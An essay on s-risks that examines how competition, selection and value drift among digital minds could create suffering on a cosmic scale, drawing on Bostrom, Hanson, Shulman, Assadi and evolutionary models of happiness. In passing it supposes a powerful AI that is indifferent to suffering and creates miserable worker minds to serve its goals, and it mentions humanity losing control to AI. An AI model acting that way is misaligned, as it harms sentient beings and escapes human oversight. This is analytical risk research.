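# Suffering on a cosmic scale: how competition, selection and value drift could cause it, and whether other goods could outweigh it

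## What is claimed, and what the claim needs

An s-risk, or suffering risk, is a risk that the future will contain suffering on a cosmic scale. Researchers began using the term in the 2010s, and much of the early work came from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a small research group. One argument is that competition between firms, states or other groups could fill the future with beings whose lives are mostly suffering, even though no one involved wants that outcome.

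Suppose that software can do nearly all office work, and that some of this software can feel. A firm that needs more accountants copies one instead of training them. A few versions keep their attention on the books slightly longer than the rest, because unfinished tasks distress them until they are done. Firms copy these versions more because they cost less per account, not because anyone prefers distress. An owner who dislikes this can keep using contented accountants, but she has to charge a little more than her rivals and loses customers. After enough rounds of copying, nearly every accountant is of the distressed kind, and they far outnumber all the humans who have ever lived.

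### What counts as an s-risk

David Althaus and Lukas Gloor gave the term "s-risk" its usual definition in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016). As first worded, it required an s-risk to involve far more suffering than Earth's whole history has contained. Sotala and Gloor kept that threshold in a journal article, *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017). But by that standard, almost any large future would count as an s-risk. If people settled thousands of planets, and life on each were about as good and as bad as life on Earth is now, the total suffering would exceed that of Earth's history many times over.

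By August 2019 the group had changed its definition of an s-risk. The suffering now has to be "significant relative to expected future suffering". Expected suffering here is the average over possible futures, weighted by probability, and it includes only suffering that people can influence. Suppose history so far holds one unit of suffering and the expected future holds a million. An event that would add ten units is an s-risk under the old wording but not under the new. Because expected suffering already includes events that are almost certain to happen, the new wording is best read as comparing the future if the event happens with the future if it doesn't.

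Neither wording requires the future to be bad on balance. Althaus and Gloor give the example of an event that creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future that already holds 10³⁵ happy ones, or one for every ten billion. They count this as an s-risk but not as an existential risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential.

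Sotala and Gloor distinguish three kinds of outcome that people tend to lump together under the word "s-risk". In an astronomical suffering outcome, a fraction of the population suffers terribly, and the population is so large that this fraction's suffering outweighs all the suffering in Earth's history. In a net suffering outcome, lives filled mainly with suffering outnumber lives filled mainly with happiness at some point in time. In a pan-generational net suffering outcome, the same is true when everyone who will ever live is counted. A classical utilitarian, who counts happiness and suffering symmetrically and adds them up, might accept an astronomical suffering outcome if it came with a far larger amount of happiness, but would never accept a pan-generational net suffering outcome. People with suffering-focused views, which give special priority to preventing suffering, are much less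 willing to trade suffering for happiness in this way.

### Harm with and without intent

Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, sorts s-risks by how the suffering comes about. An incidental s-risk arises when an efficient way of reaching some goal causes a great deal of suffering. The people responsible either don't care about the suffering or would like to avoid it but won't accept a less efficient method. Baumann's example is factory farming, where the cheapest way to meet the demand for animal products keeps the animals in miserable conditions. An agential s-risk arises when someone wants to cause harm, for instance a sadist who gains control of powerful technology. A natural s-risk arises without any powerful agent, for instance if wild animals are starving, falling ill and eating one another on a great many planets. Baumann worries least about the natural kind, because nobody has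 seen any sign of life elsewhere. If humans carried wildlife to other planets, he would class the resulting suffering as incidental.

Factory farming is a smaller-scale precedent for the mechanism, but it is not an s-risk in Baumann's sense, because an s-risk would have to involve several orders of magnitude more suffering than exists today. Baumann offers his scenarios as informed guesses and thinks that together they might cover only a small part of the risk, with the rest in scenarios nobody has yet imagined.

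The distressed accountants are an incidental case, and so are most outcomes of competition for customers, territory or influence. Conflict is harder to classify. Max Daniel, in the talk that became the Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks* (2017), retells a television story in which a copied human mind named Greta refuses to run her owner's smart home. A technician, Matt, speeds up her time, so that she lives through months of solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds. Daniel rightly points out that Matt doesn't value her suffering and only wants her to comply. But Matt does cause it on purpose, and Baumann counts threats made to force the other side to yield as agential, so the border between incidental and agential harm isn't clear. This doesn't undermine Daniel's broader conclusion that severe suffering on a large scale doesn't need rare motives such as sadism or hatred.

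The argument that competition could produce an s-risk has four links:

1. There will be very many beings.
2. Competition, rather than anyone's choice, sets their traits or their treatment.
3. Those traits or that treatment involve severe suffering.
4. The state lasts.

Althaus and Gloor stress that an s-risk could come about in many ways, so the chance of at least one occurring may be fairly high even if each is unlikely. This applies to s-risks as a whole, and any single route through competition still needs all four links to hold.

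### Very many beings

If the future population stays small, competition can still make lives miserable, but the result would be a grave wrong on one planet, like factory farming today, rather than an s-risk. The argument that the population could become very large depends on settling space and on digital minds, meaning minds that run on computers.

Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, estimates how many digital minds starlight could power. He assumes that each mind needs about 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses, and that 1 per cent of starlight goes to running them. One per cent of the Sun's output is on the order of 10²⁴ watts, enough for around 10²³ minds at a time. Multiplying by the number of stars in the Milky Way gives 10³⁴. Multiplying again by eight billion galaxies, his figure here for those that people could in principle affect, gives close to 10⁴⁴.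 If each mind lives for a century and this continues for about a trillion years, the total is 10⁵⁴ lives, compared with the roughly 10¹¹ humans who have lived so far.

These figures are rough estimates of capacity, not forecasts, and Newberry calls them illustrative. He puts the Milky Way's capacity at 10²⁵ biological humans, but multiplying his figure for the Solar System (2 × 10¹⁹) by his number of stars (10¹¹) gives about 10³⁰. Other estimates differ a good deal from his. For example, he cites Bostrom's figure of at least 10⁵⁸ digital lives over the whole future, which is ten thousand times his own total.

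None of this seems to matter much to the argument. Dividing 10⁴⁴ by a trillion still leaves 10³² minds. Large numbers don't require digital minds either, since 2 × 10¹⁹ biological people around a single star would be billions of times the present population. The argument does depend on someone settling space, or at least building enormous numbers of minds at home, and no calculation of capacity can show that anyone will.

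### Competition in place of choice

Selection is the process by which types that copy themselves or gain resources faster come to make up more of a population. It requires that members differ, that copies inherit those differences, and that the differences affect how many copies there are. Nobody has to plan the result. Suppose 99 accountants in 100 belong to a contented type whose numbers grow by 10 per cent a year, and the other belongs to a driven type whose numbers grow by 15 per cent. After a century the driven type makes up about 46 per cent of all accountants, and after two centuries almost 99 per cent. The contented type's share falls even though nobody has removed any contented accountants and their numbers have kept growing.

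The arithmetic that applies to genes also applies to anything else that spreads at different rates, including business practices, customs and moral values. Competition can also change how beings live without changing their traits. If workers who get no rest produce more per hour of computer time, firms that allow rest lose ground to firms that don't, whatever traits the workers have.

A government, or an agreement that everyone keeps, could instead decide which minds people may create and how they may use them. The outcome would then depend on what the people in charge want, and one could try to persuade them. Competition would no longer be the cause, but s-risks would still be possible. Althaus and Gloor describe a single powerful AI that is indifferent to suffering and builds a fleet of "worker bots" because they serve its goals. The workers may suffer even though the AI has no rivals.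 So if this link fails, it rules out one explanation of how an s-risk could arise, but not others.

### Severe suffering

Selection doesn't favour suffering as such. If contentment made workers more productive, it would spread, and the workforce would be enormous and fairly happy. So unless there is some reason to think that the traits or treatment that win out are painful, the argument leads only to a crowded and competitive future, not a terrible one.

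Writers on s-risks use biology to explain how selection could cause suffering on a vast scale. Althaus and Gloor cite Darwinian evolution as a precedent, since it is a morally indifferent process that produced a vast amount of misery in wild animals. They allow that such processes can make happy minds too. Baumann adds that since evolution uses pain, learning may be more efficient with negative signals, and that a sufficiently advanced learning program might suffer from them. But a negative signal in a program is a number that makes some behaviour less likely, and whether it causes suffering depends on whether the program can feel.

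Philosophers dispute the assumption that digital minds can feel. DiGiovanni, in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, says only that they might be able to suffer according to some theories of consciousness, and calls the position controversial. Daniel is more confident, and says that most contemporary views in the philosophy of mind allow for artificial sentience in principle. The usual argument for artificial sentience is a thought experiment in which someone replaces the neurons of a living brain one at a time with chips that do the same job. The person behaves as before, and it is hard to say at which replacement feeling would stop. Sceptics reply that the feeling could fade while the behaviour carried on, or that feeling depends on the biology of a living body, so a simulated brain would not feel pain.

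The replacement argument, if it works, is strongest for emulations, which are digital minds that copy the structure of a particular human brain. It gives much less support to the idea that a quite different program feels anything. And showing that digital minds could feel in principle doesn't establish which systems would feel or what they would feel.

Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, concludes that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, with an uncertainty of several orders of magnitude. He counts systems by traits that an observer can check: stable goals, a coherent personality, general intelligence, and the ability to learn and to act in an environment. A system could have all five and feel nothing, and Shiller deliberately leaves open whether the systems he counts have feelings. He says that current AI systems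 matter morally in their own right only if most mainstream theories are wrong, or if the systems meet the theories' requirements in some way that isn't obvious. In his median case, most digital minds are companions, assistants and game characters for consumers, and their numbers roughly follow the number of humans. The scenarios with by far the most minds are unlikely, and in those scenarios most of the minds are simulation participants and replacements for office workers.

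If digital minds can't feel, the accountants in the opening example are just software, and the argument has to rely on animals and biological people. If digital minds can feel, people might still not notice. Daniel suggests that the first ones to feel anything might be "voiceless", unable to tell anyone in words that something is wrong.

### A state that lasts

A terrible century would be a very small part of a trillion years. If later generations could recognize and fix what had gone wrong, the suffering might still far exceed all the suffering in history, and so meet the older definition of an s-risk, but be small compared with the suffering one should expect from the future as a whole. Later happy lives might also outnumber the unhappy ones, which would make this a net suffering outcome but not a pan-generational one. So the argument needs a reason why such conditions would last, and competition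 may or may not provide one. While competition lasted, the pressure that produced the distressed accountants would keep anyone from going back to contented ones, but competition can end through agreement or one side's victory.

DiGiovanni uses the term "persistent state" for a condition that the world, once in it, doesn't leave for a very long time, if ever. He uses the concept to answer the objection that nobody can foresee the effects of present actions over millions of years. If the world is heading for one of several persistent states, and some are more prone to s-risks than others, then we only need to foresee events up to the point where one sets in. He grants that it may be very hard to tell which states are dangerous, and just as hard to stop a gradual slide into them. Stopping the slide is the more serious difficulty where selection is at work, because when a type gains a few per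 cent a year, there is no particular moment at which to object.

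## How competition could settle the future and drive incomes to subsistence

Farming may have taken over most of the world through small gains of this kind, without any collective decision to adopt it. Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* uses this as its main historical example of what he calls an evolutionary future, in which competition pushes the world "in a direction that almost no one would have chosen".

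In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi counts only the choice of the people who held power before the competition began. If digital workers came to love work so much that they approved of a world with nothing else in it, their approval would make no difference. He expects that whoever lives in the future will find it reasonable, whatever it is like. He also leaves out extinction, compromises that satisfy nobody fully, and competition that someone set up on purpose, such as a regulated market.

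Such a future is not bad by definition. In the interview, Assadi allows that an unguided process might happen to produce something people would have chosen anyway, and says he is mainly interested in whether they could have chosen at all.

### The spread of farming

Assadi argues that farming spread because it produced more food from the same amount of land. It could support larger populations than foraging, so farmers tended to win fights over territory. Foragers moved away, died or took up farming. Stone Age people had no way to decide together whether farming should spread, and Assadi doubts that they would have chosen what happened.

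Ancient DNA gives the story some support in Europe. *Ancient genomics* describes a farmer who lived in Sweden about 5,000 years ago and was more closely related to southern Europeans than to three contemporary hunter-gatherers from Sweden. This suggests that farmers migrated north, rather than local foragers simply taking up farming. It doesn't show how much fighting there was, since a higher birth rate among farmers could explain much of their spread.

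Whether farming made life worse is a separate question, and most of the evidence comes from bones. In the 1980s researchers found that adult height tended to fall, and signs of bone disease to increase, where people took up farming. Later studies have largely confirmed this, according to *Evolution of Lactase Persistence*, although in some places height held steady or rose a little. One plausible reason for a decline is that farmers depend heavily on a single food web, whereas foragers draw on several and can survive the failure of one, as *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* points out. Another is that irrigation gives disease-carrying insects more places to breed. *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming* (Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock, 2016) examined 407 adult skeletons from Central and Southeast Europe and found stunted growth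 after farming arrived, followed by about 6,000 years of gradual recovery.

But short stature doesn't always indicate poor health. *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* reports that European hunter-gatherers carried genes for tallness and that genetically predicted height dropped sharply when farming arrived, so part of the change in height may reflect a change in population. Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues (2022), in *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation*, tried to account for this by analysing bones and genomes together. They still concluded that early European farmers were in relatively poor health, and suggested worse nutrition or more disease as a partial cause.

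Stock, Pomeroy and colleagues (2023), in *Long-term trends in human body size track regional variation in subsistence transitions*, think that researchers have been too quick to interpret falling height as a sign of declining health. They compared 3,507 skeletons from 366 sites, spanning 25,000 years. According to Western University's *Milk consumption increased ancient human body size, finds study* (2023), bodies grew taller and heavier between 7,000 and 2,000 years ago in some regions where people evolved the ability to digest milk as adults, against the trend elsewhere.

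Judging health from skeletons also runs into a general problem that archaeologists call the osteological paradox. Disease takes time to mark a bone, so someone tough enough to survive it for years leaves a more damaged skeleton than someone who dies quickly. A healthier population can therefore leave sicker-looking remains, as McFadden, Anderson and colleagues (2026) explain in their review of the problem, *From Optimism to Opportunity*. They add that many researchers mention the paradox but don't change their approach.

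My reading would be too generous to the critics if it treated the decline as an illusion.

Early farmers were smaller in many regions and probably less healthy in many of those, but the size of the harm is uncertain and varied from place to place. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* raises the possibility that early farmers in the central Mediterranean put less energy into growing and more into having children. This rival explanation for their smaller size still fits Assadi's story, because competition for land would favor that shift.

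Farming may also have reduced people's leisure. Among the Agta of the Philippines, who both forage and farm, people who farm more spend less time resting, according to *Contemporary small-scale subsistence populations offer unique insights into human musculoskeletal health*. But none of this measures how people felt, and a shorter, sicker and busier life can still contain more enjoyment than suffering. Farming is therefore a much stronger precedent for competition overriding choice than for competition producing lives dominated by suffering.

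Assadi grants that many practices survive in the modern world even though they seem to be a handicap. For example, some countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels. He thinks this freedom from selection may be temporary. People who live far above subsistence can keep habits that put them at a disadvantage, and technology now changes so fast that selection has little time to favour the practices that suit any one stage of it. If growth and invention slow down, both protections weaken.

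### Three ways to keep the choice open

Assadi names three conditions that could stop competition from deciding the outcome: a world government, strong coordination among separate powers, and a strong advantage for defence over attack.

A world government could ban a practice that pays in the short run but does harm in the long run, because no outsider could gain by continuing it. Political units have grown over time, from bands to states to superpowers, but no state has ever ruled the whole world. One might form by agreement, or through an ideology that nobody yet foresees. Someone predicting in the year 600 who would rule the Middle East would have considered Persia and Byzantium and missed the rise of Islam. A world government might also form by conquest. By Assadi's figures, the industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1 per cent to about 15 per cent, and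 a country that started at 15 per cent and made a similar leap could end up with nearly all of it. If several countries speed up their growth together, the balance between them may hardly change. A world government would also have to last, since even a million years is a small part of the time left for life on Earth.

Separate powers can sometimes coordinate without a ruler. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences, drew lots for numbered fishing spots and moved along one spot each day, and they enforced these rules themselves. States have similarly cooperated to limit chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

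War shows why coordination often fails. Suppose two countries agree that the first has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war over some territory. They could divide it 60 to 40 and avoid the fighting. But the second country has to worry that the first, now stronger, will come back for the rest. The two sides also often disagree about the odds, because neither can reveal its strength without giving away military secrets.

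Technology might help with both problems. Countries could put large sums in escrow and lose them if they break a treaty, or jointly build machines to enforce it. Assadi doesn't assume this would work. The winner of a 2015 programming contest with a nuclear disarmament theme wrote harmless-looking code that could make a detector accept an object containing very little fissile material as a warhead. Some writers expect advanced AI systems to prove their good faith by sharing their code, but such systems may understand their own workings no better than we understand our brains.

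A strong defensive advantage would make agreement unnecessary. The sea once protected foragers on remote islands, possibly including the Andaman Islands, from farmers who would otherwise have displaced them. Distance in space might protect future societies in the same way, and in tens of billions of years the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from one another. A group with values that put it at a competitive disadvantage could compete hard until it was safe, then live by those values. It would have to be very patient and keep the same values throughout.

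### What the multiplication gives

Assadi argues that if an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of these conditions, its probability can't be lower than the probability that all three are missing:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Illustrative values of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5 give a product of 0.21. These values assume that humanity neither dies out nor loses control to AI first. If there is a 10 per cent chance that one of these happens first, the product falls to about 0.19.

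Assadi concludes that dismissing the possibility takes a specific set of very confident beliefs. Putting each of the three factors at 0.2 gives a product of 0.008, and 80 per cent confidence isn't extreme. But 0.2 is harder to defend for the second factor than for the first, because the later factors are conditional on the earlier failures. If no world government ever forms, one likely reason is that the great powers find it hard to agree, which also makes strong coordination less likely.

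The bound also assumes it is "inevitable" that competition prevails when none of the three conditions holds. Even then, habit and luck might keep some societies on a course they like. If competition would prevail in only 80 per cent of such cases, the bound falls from 0.21 to about 0.17. But a world government could exist and do nothing about competition, which would raise the true probability.

None of the factors concerns anyone's welfare, so the product gives a lower bound on the chance of an unchosen future but not on the chance of a miserable one. Estimating the latter requires multiplying by the probability that an unchosen future is dominated by suffering. If that probability is one in ten, 0.21 becomes 0.021, and if it is one in a thousand, 0.21 becomes 0.00021. Assadi gives no estimate of this probability and leaves the quality of life in such a future to later work.

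### Why present wealth might not last

Average income rises only when output grows faster than population. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) argues that the current gap between these growth rates is a temporary disequilibrium. Evolution gave humans a desire for sex and a fondness for children, but little desire for descendants as such. For example, hardly any men donate to every sperm bank that would take them, though a man who wanted as many offspring as possible would.

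Bostrom expects that selection would close the gap if technology and society stood still for long enough. People who wanted very large families, or who disliked birth control, would have more descendants until their preferences became common. Culture could have the same effect sooner. The Hutterites, a religious group that opposes birth control, average nine children per woman in the research he cites. If all nine survive and mothers give birth at 30 on average, the population grows by about 5 per cent a year, which is faster than the world economy usually grows.

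For biological humans this is far from certain. Children can leave the group they grew up in, and if enough of them adopt the habits of the majority, the high-fertility group never takes over. The research note *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth* argues against the inference. Assadi recommends it in the Hear This Idea interview and treats the question as open.

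Digital minds would change the situation much more quickly. A copy needs no childhood, so Bostrom thinks a population of uploads, his word for emulations, could double in days or less. At one doubling a week, a single mind would have about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ copies after a year. Even if most minds didn't want to copy themselves, a few willing ones would be enough to produce this growth. A government that guaranteed every copy a minimum income and set no limit on copying would soon go bankrupt, however fast its economy grew.

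Settling space would not solve the problem for long, as Bostrom notes. Settlers who spread in every direction at a constant speed occupy a sphere whose radius is proportional to the time t since departure. Its volume is proportional to t³ and increases at a rate proportional to 3t², so its relative growth rate is 3/t. This is 3 per cent a year after 100 years, 0.3 per cent after 1,000 and 0.03 per cent after 10,000.

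If the population grows by a steady 1 per cent a year, territory grows faster than population until year 300 and more slowly after that. Territory per person in year 300 is about 3.7 times its year-100 level. By year 1,000 it has fallen to about an eighth of the year-100 level, and by year 2,000 to less than a twenty-thousandth. If the population grows by only 0.1 per cent a year, territory per person peaks after 3,000 years instead of 300.

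Better technology could get more out of each unit of territory, but probably not without limit. Assadi finds it plausible that under fixed laws of nature there is a best way to do most tasks, so that improvements get smaller as people approach it.

The arithmetic shows that steady population growth must eventually stop, but not that incomes must fall to subsistence first. A society that limited copying could stop growing while everyone was still rich, and Bostrom's conclusion explicitly assumes that no such limits exist. The prediction of subsistence incomes therefore depends on the same failure of control that Assadi describes.

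### An economy of copies

Robin Hanson, an economist who has written about emulations since the 1990s, expects something like subsistence to return. His 2009 essay "This Is the Dream Time" describes the present as a brief period in which wealth lets people keep beliefs and habits that don't help them survive. Assadi illustrates the idea with a subsistence fisherman, who can't be wrong for long about where the fish are, whereas someone in a rich country can be wrong about foreign politics for a lifetime without personal consequence.

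Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy in which emulations do nearly all the work. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, draws on Hanson's earlier papers to explain how copying would drive down wages. Suppose an emulated accountant costs $1 an hour to run and her work sells for $30. Whoever makes another copy gains $29 an hour, so people keep making copies. The extra accountants lower the price of accounting, and their demand for computers raises the cost of running them. Copying stops being profitable when the two meet, at perhaps $2 an hour, and the accountant then earns just enough to pay for her hardware.

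The prediction of subsistence incomes applies to those who live on wages. People who own computers, land or energy could become very rich in the same economy. The prediction also depends on free copying and strong competition. If a few owners restricted the number of copies, they could keep the price of work high, though they might keep the extra income for themselves.

At subsistence, small differences in productivity can determine which lineages of copies survive. If one lineage gets 5 per cent more work out of an hour of computing, it can pay up to 5 per cent more for the hardware. Less productive lineages that live only on their wages can't match that price, so they can no longer afford to run.

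Shulman thinks the winners would be superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Part of their advantage would come from saving an emulation when she is rested and alert, starting a copy for each short task, and deleting the copy afterwards. Shulman estimates that this could multiply output severalfold for work that takes less than an hour. Emulations who cared about their own survival would resist deletion. Some minds might accept it, since more than a third of philosophers in a survey he cites accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys her body and builds an exact copy elsewhere.

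If the copies don't mind being deleted, it isn't obvious that deletion harms them. Shulman's account of how superorganisms would improve themselves is more worrying. They could try training methods on thousands or millions of copies, or alter the emulation software to mimic drugs, brain surgery and genetic changes. He expects most of these alterations to leave the subjects impaired or mentally ill. The superorganism would delete the failures and build the next generation from the successes. This could involve a great deal of suffering even if the resulting workers were content, although how much would depend on how long the failed copies ran.

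A country could forbid all this, but it would risk falling behind countries that didn't. Shulman imagines a war in which striking first destroys the enemy and retaliation kills 90 per cent of the attacker's population. People who value their own lives would see that as a catastrophe, but a superorganism could soon restore its members from saved copies, so for it the deaths would resemble ordinary deletion and replacement.

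The same traits could also end competition. Copies with known and stable values could serve as trustworthy inspectors, and rival superorganisms could set up joint teams to watch one another. Returning the inspectors to a saved state would stop them from taking secrets back to their own side. Shulman therefore thinks that emulations might form a singleton more easily than humans, using Bostrom's term for a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level. But selection could change their values a great deal before they formed one.

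### Workers without minds, and minds without fun

Bostrom's 2004 paper describes two scenarios of where unguided competition might lead. In the first, emulations begin to buy mental functions they used to perform themselves. One stops doing arithmetic because a specialist module does it more cheaply. Others hire modules for language, and eventually for decisions about their own lives. Emulations that keep performing these functions themselves lose ground to those that don't. The result may be a rich and complex economy in which nothing is conscious.

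Bostrom considers this a catastrophe because nobody would be left to benefit from the wealth. But the finished state isn't an s-risk, since nobody in it could feel anything. For someone who cares only about preventing suffering, it would be better than many of the alternatives. Any suffering would have to occur during the transition. Bostrom also allows that this outcome may not be the most efficient one, since mental functions might work best in bundles about the size of a human mind.

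In the second scenario the workers stay conscious but do nothing except work. Humour, friendship, music and play disappear because they no longer help anyone compete. Bostrom describes "non-stop high-intensity drudgery" aimed at improving the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. He calls this world radically impoverished, which mainly means it lacks good things. The drudgery might be painful, dull or neutral, and the scenario would be an s-risk only if it were painful.

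Useless pleasures might survive as signals. A peacock's tail shows that the bird is fit because a weak bird would struggle to bear the burden. Bostrom doubts that signaling would protect such pleasures for long. Many displays serve to attract mates, and emulations can reproduce without sex. An auditor could also inspect a mind directly, which would be easier than inferring its quality from displays such as humor. And some burdensome signals, such as gang violence, aren't worth preserving.

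He also distinguishes two ways beings who enjoy life could lose. They might run out of resources and die out, or they might survive without their numbers falling while their share of the population shrinks towards zero. In the second case, whether the result is an s-risk depends almost entirely on what the growing majority feels.

Bostrom thinks that only a singleton could reliably prevent these outcomes. It could tax outsourcing, subsidize minds that enjoy life, or ban the most dangerous types. A single country that tried this would become less competitive, and selection would continue among countries. A singleton could be a world government, a stable alliance, or a widely shared moral code with some means of enforcement. Assadi's third condition suggests that "only" is too strong, because a society that nobody can successfully attack could also survive despite being inefficient. Bostrom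 also warns that a singleton might turn out to be a permanent and oppressive regime.

### From poverty to misery

Hanson doesn't regard subsistence as a reason for despair. Until about two centuries ago most people lived close to it, and most of them seem to have found their lives worth living. His emulations also needn't feel the hunger, cold and illness that helped make poverty terrible, and pleasant virtual surroundings would cost little.

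This has some merit. In a poor farming population, hunger and disease help hold the population at its limit. An economy of emulations can reach its limit without either, because people stop making copies that can't pay for their hardware. But the fact that poor people wanted to go on living is only moderate evidence that their lives were good, because selection would favour a strong will to live whether or not they were.

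Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, takes a darker view of competition in his essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). When a contest rewards one thing, someone can usually get ahead by giving up something else that people value, and the rest must follow or lose. Over time, everything that doesn't help competitors win disappears. In Hanson's economy, friendship and leisure would last only until someone found a way to work better without them. This argument is a good reason to expect a loss of value but a weaker reason to expect suffering, because the same pressure would also remove pain that didn't help anyone win.

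In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an excerpt from his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) argues that we could infer little about how emulations feel from their living conditions. A worker could be miserable in a virtual palace or delighted in a bare room, because owners could adjust its mood directly, with the digital equivalent of drugs or surgery. In a competitive market, they would choose whichever mood produced the most output.

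Bostrom doesn't find much comfort in present human happiness. Across the world, people rate their happiness at an average of about 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4, and income per person has only a modest effect. That supports Hanson's claim that people can be poor without being miserable. But this evidence comes from minds that evolved among hunter-gatherers, where cheerfulness may have spread because it made people popular. An employer of emulations might get more from workers with an anxious fixation on avoiding mistakes. Bostrom compares the worst case to running on a steep treadmill for 49 years, with death as the next break. He adds that joyful eagerness might equally be the most productive state, in which case the same economy could be close to paradise. He claims only that we don't know which it would be.

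Poverty still matters to the argument, because it leaves employers unable to afford kindness. The owner in the accountant example could keep contented workers while she had some profit to spare. At subsistence she has none, so if distress raises output even slightly, she has to accept distress in her workers or go out of business.

Bostrom suggests an escape hatch that would let workers choose death if their lives became worse than not existing. This would cost an owner very little if the work was tolerable, since a saved copy could replace any worker who left. But if the work was unbearable, each new copy might leave too, and the job would go undone. So owners who profited from misery would have the most to lose by offering the hatch, and in a competitive market they would have no reason to offer it unless all their rivals had to as well.

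## Whether minds shaped by selection would suffer more than they enjoy

Animals offer the best evidence on which feelings competition favours, because natural selection has shaped theirs for hundreds of millions of years. A mouse that finds burns painful stays away from fire, and one that enjoys eating looks for food. Such feelings become more common if they help mice leave more offspring, but selection doesn't favour happiness for its own sake. Burnham and Phelan (2023), in *Biological welfare economics*, argue that natural selection shaped all human emotions for the sole purpose of changing behaviour in ways that raise people's relative reproductive success. "Sole" is probably too strong, since some pain, such as that of arthritis in old age, helps nobody reproduce.

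The economist Yew-Kwang Ng asked in 1995 why a starving animal should suffer at all, when it might look for food just as hard if starving were slightly pleasant and eating were wonderful. His answer, which Shlegeris (2016) quotes in a blog post on how rewards evolve, is that strong feelings of either kind use up energy and tissue, so an animal saves both by feeling roughly neutral most of the time and having strong feelings only when something important happens.

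### Why better conditions need not feel better

The economists Rayo and Becker (2007), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, treat happiness as a tool for comparing options. In their example, a forager decides where to look for fruit. Her harvest depends on her choice and on luck, and her happiness afterwards depends on the harvest. She picks whichever option would make her happiest on average.

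Two limits make the instrument imperfect. Her happiness has an upper and a lower bound, because a brain can produce only so much of it. She also can't rank two options if the happiness she expects from them differs by less than some small amount.

Suppose happiness runs from 0 to 1, she can't feel a difference smaller than 0.01, and her happiness rises evenly from 0 at no fruit to 1 at 1,000 fruit. Each extra fruit adds 0.001, so she can't tell the best tree from one that yields nine fewer. If all the trees within reach yield between 40 and 60 fruit, a scale that runs from 0 at 40 to 1 at 60 would serve her much better, because each fruit would add 0.05. But if she then moves to a valley where trees yield between 140 and 160, every tree is above the top of her scale, so they all feel equally good. She will choose well again only once the scale has moved up, and by then 150 fruit will feel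 no better than 50 used to.

Rayo and Becker work out which scale would lead to the largest harvests. As the smallest difference she can feel shrinks towards zero, the best scale approaches a single step, where she feels 1 if her harvest is at least what the best choice would yield on average, and 0 otherwise. If departures from a neutral mood burden the body, the step becomes a smooth S-shaped curve.

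The step has to move when conditions change. In the simplest version with many periods, luck carries over from one period to the next, so if she always chooses well, her harvest in period t is

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + zₜ

where zₜ is the new luck. The best forecast of today's harvest is yesterday's, so that is where the step goes, and she is happy whenever she does at least as well as yesterday. If good and bad luck are equally likely, she is happy half the time, whether she usually gathers 50 fruit or 5,000. A lasting improvement makes her happy on the day it arrives and has no effect on her average happiness after that.

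Neighbours matter for a similar reason. If everyone in the valley has a good year, her own good harvest is weak evidence that she chose well, so the best scale compares her harvest with theirs. When a neighbour becomes permanently richer, she feels worse for a while and then gets used to it. People may not foresee these effects. Psychologists find that people routinely overestimate how much happiness their choices will bring, and *The Evolution of Decision and Experienced Utilities* (Robson and Samuelson, 2010) suggests that this error may be an evolved solution to a design problem.

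If the model is right, it supports Hanson's view that emulations at subsistence needn't be miserable, since falling income would hurt only for a time. The model explains why happiness keeps returning to an average, but it can't show whether that average is pleasant, because 0 and 1 are only labels for the two ends of the range. The bottom could be mild disappointment or agony, and every result above would stay the same.

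Nor do all feelings adapt. An animal that got used to hunger would stop looking for food and die.

### Why the worst feelings may be stronger than the best

A single event can end an animal's reproduction, but hardly any single event can add as much. A deer that could expect ten more fawns loses all ten if a wolf catches it, whereas one mating gains it one or two. If the strength of a feeling depends on how many offspring are at stake, the worst pains should be stronger than the greatest pleasures. Most people's preferences seem to fit this. Reducing Suffering's *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?* observes that most of us would not accept torture in exchange for any single emotional event of the same length.

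Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the "evolutionary asymmetry objection" against suffering-focused ethics* argues against the objection that winning could have mattered more than dying because a very powerful man in the distant past could have had dozens of children. Those children would come from many separate matings over many years, while death would prevent them all at once. I think that is right about single events, though it leaves open how large the difference in feeling should be.

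Another reason for fear to be common is that missing a threat can harm an animal far more than a false alarm. Suppose that running away uses 1 unit of energy, and that staying put when a predator is there does as much harm as losing 100 units. Running is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a predator is above 1 per cent. An animal that hears a rustle with a 2 per cent chance of being a wolf should therefore run, even though 98 out of 100 such escapes are unnecessary. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse calls this the smoke detector principle, because people accept many false alarms from burnt toast so as not to miss a fire. False alarms do little to reduce an animal's reproduction, but it still feels the fear each time.

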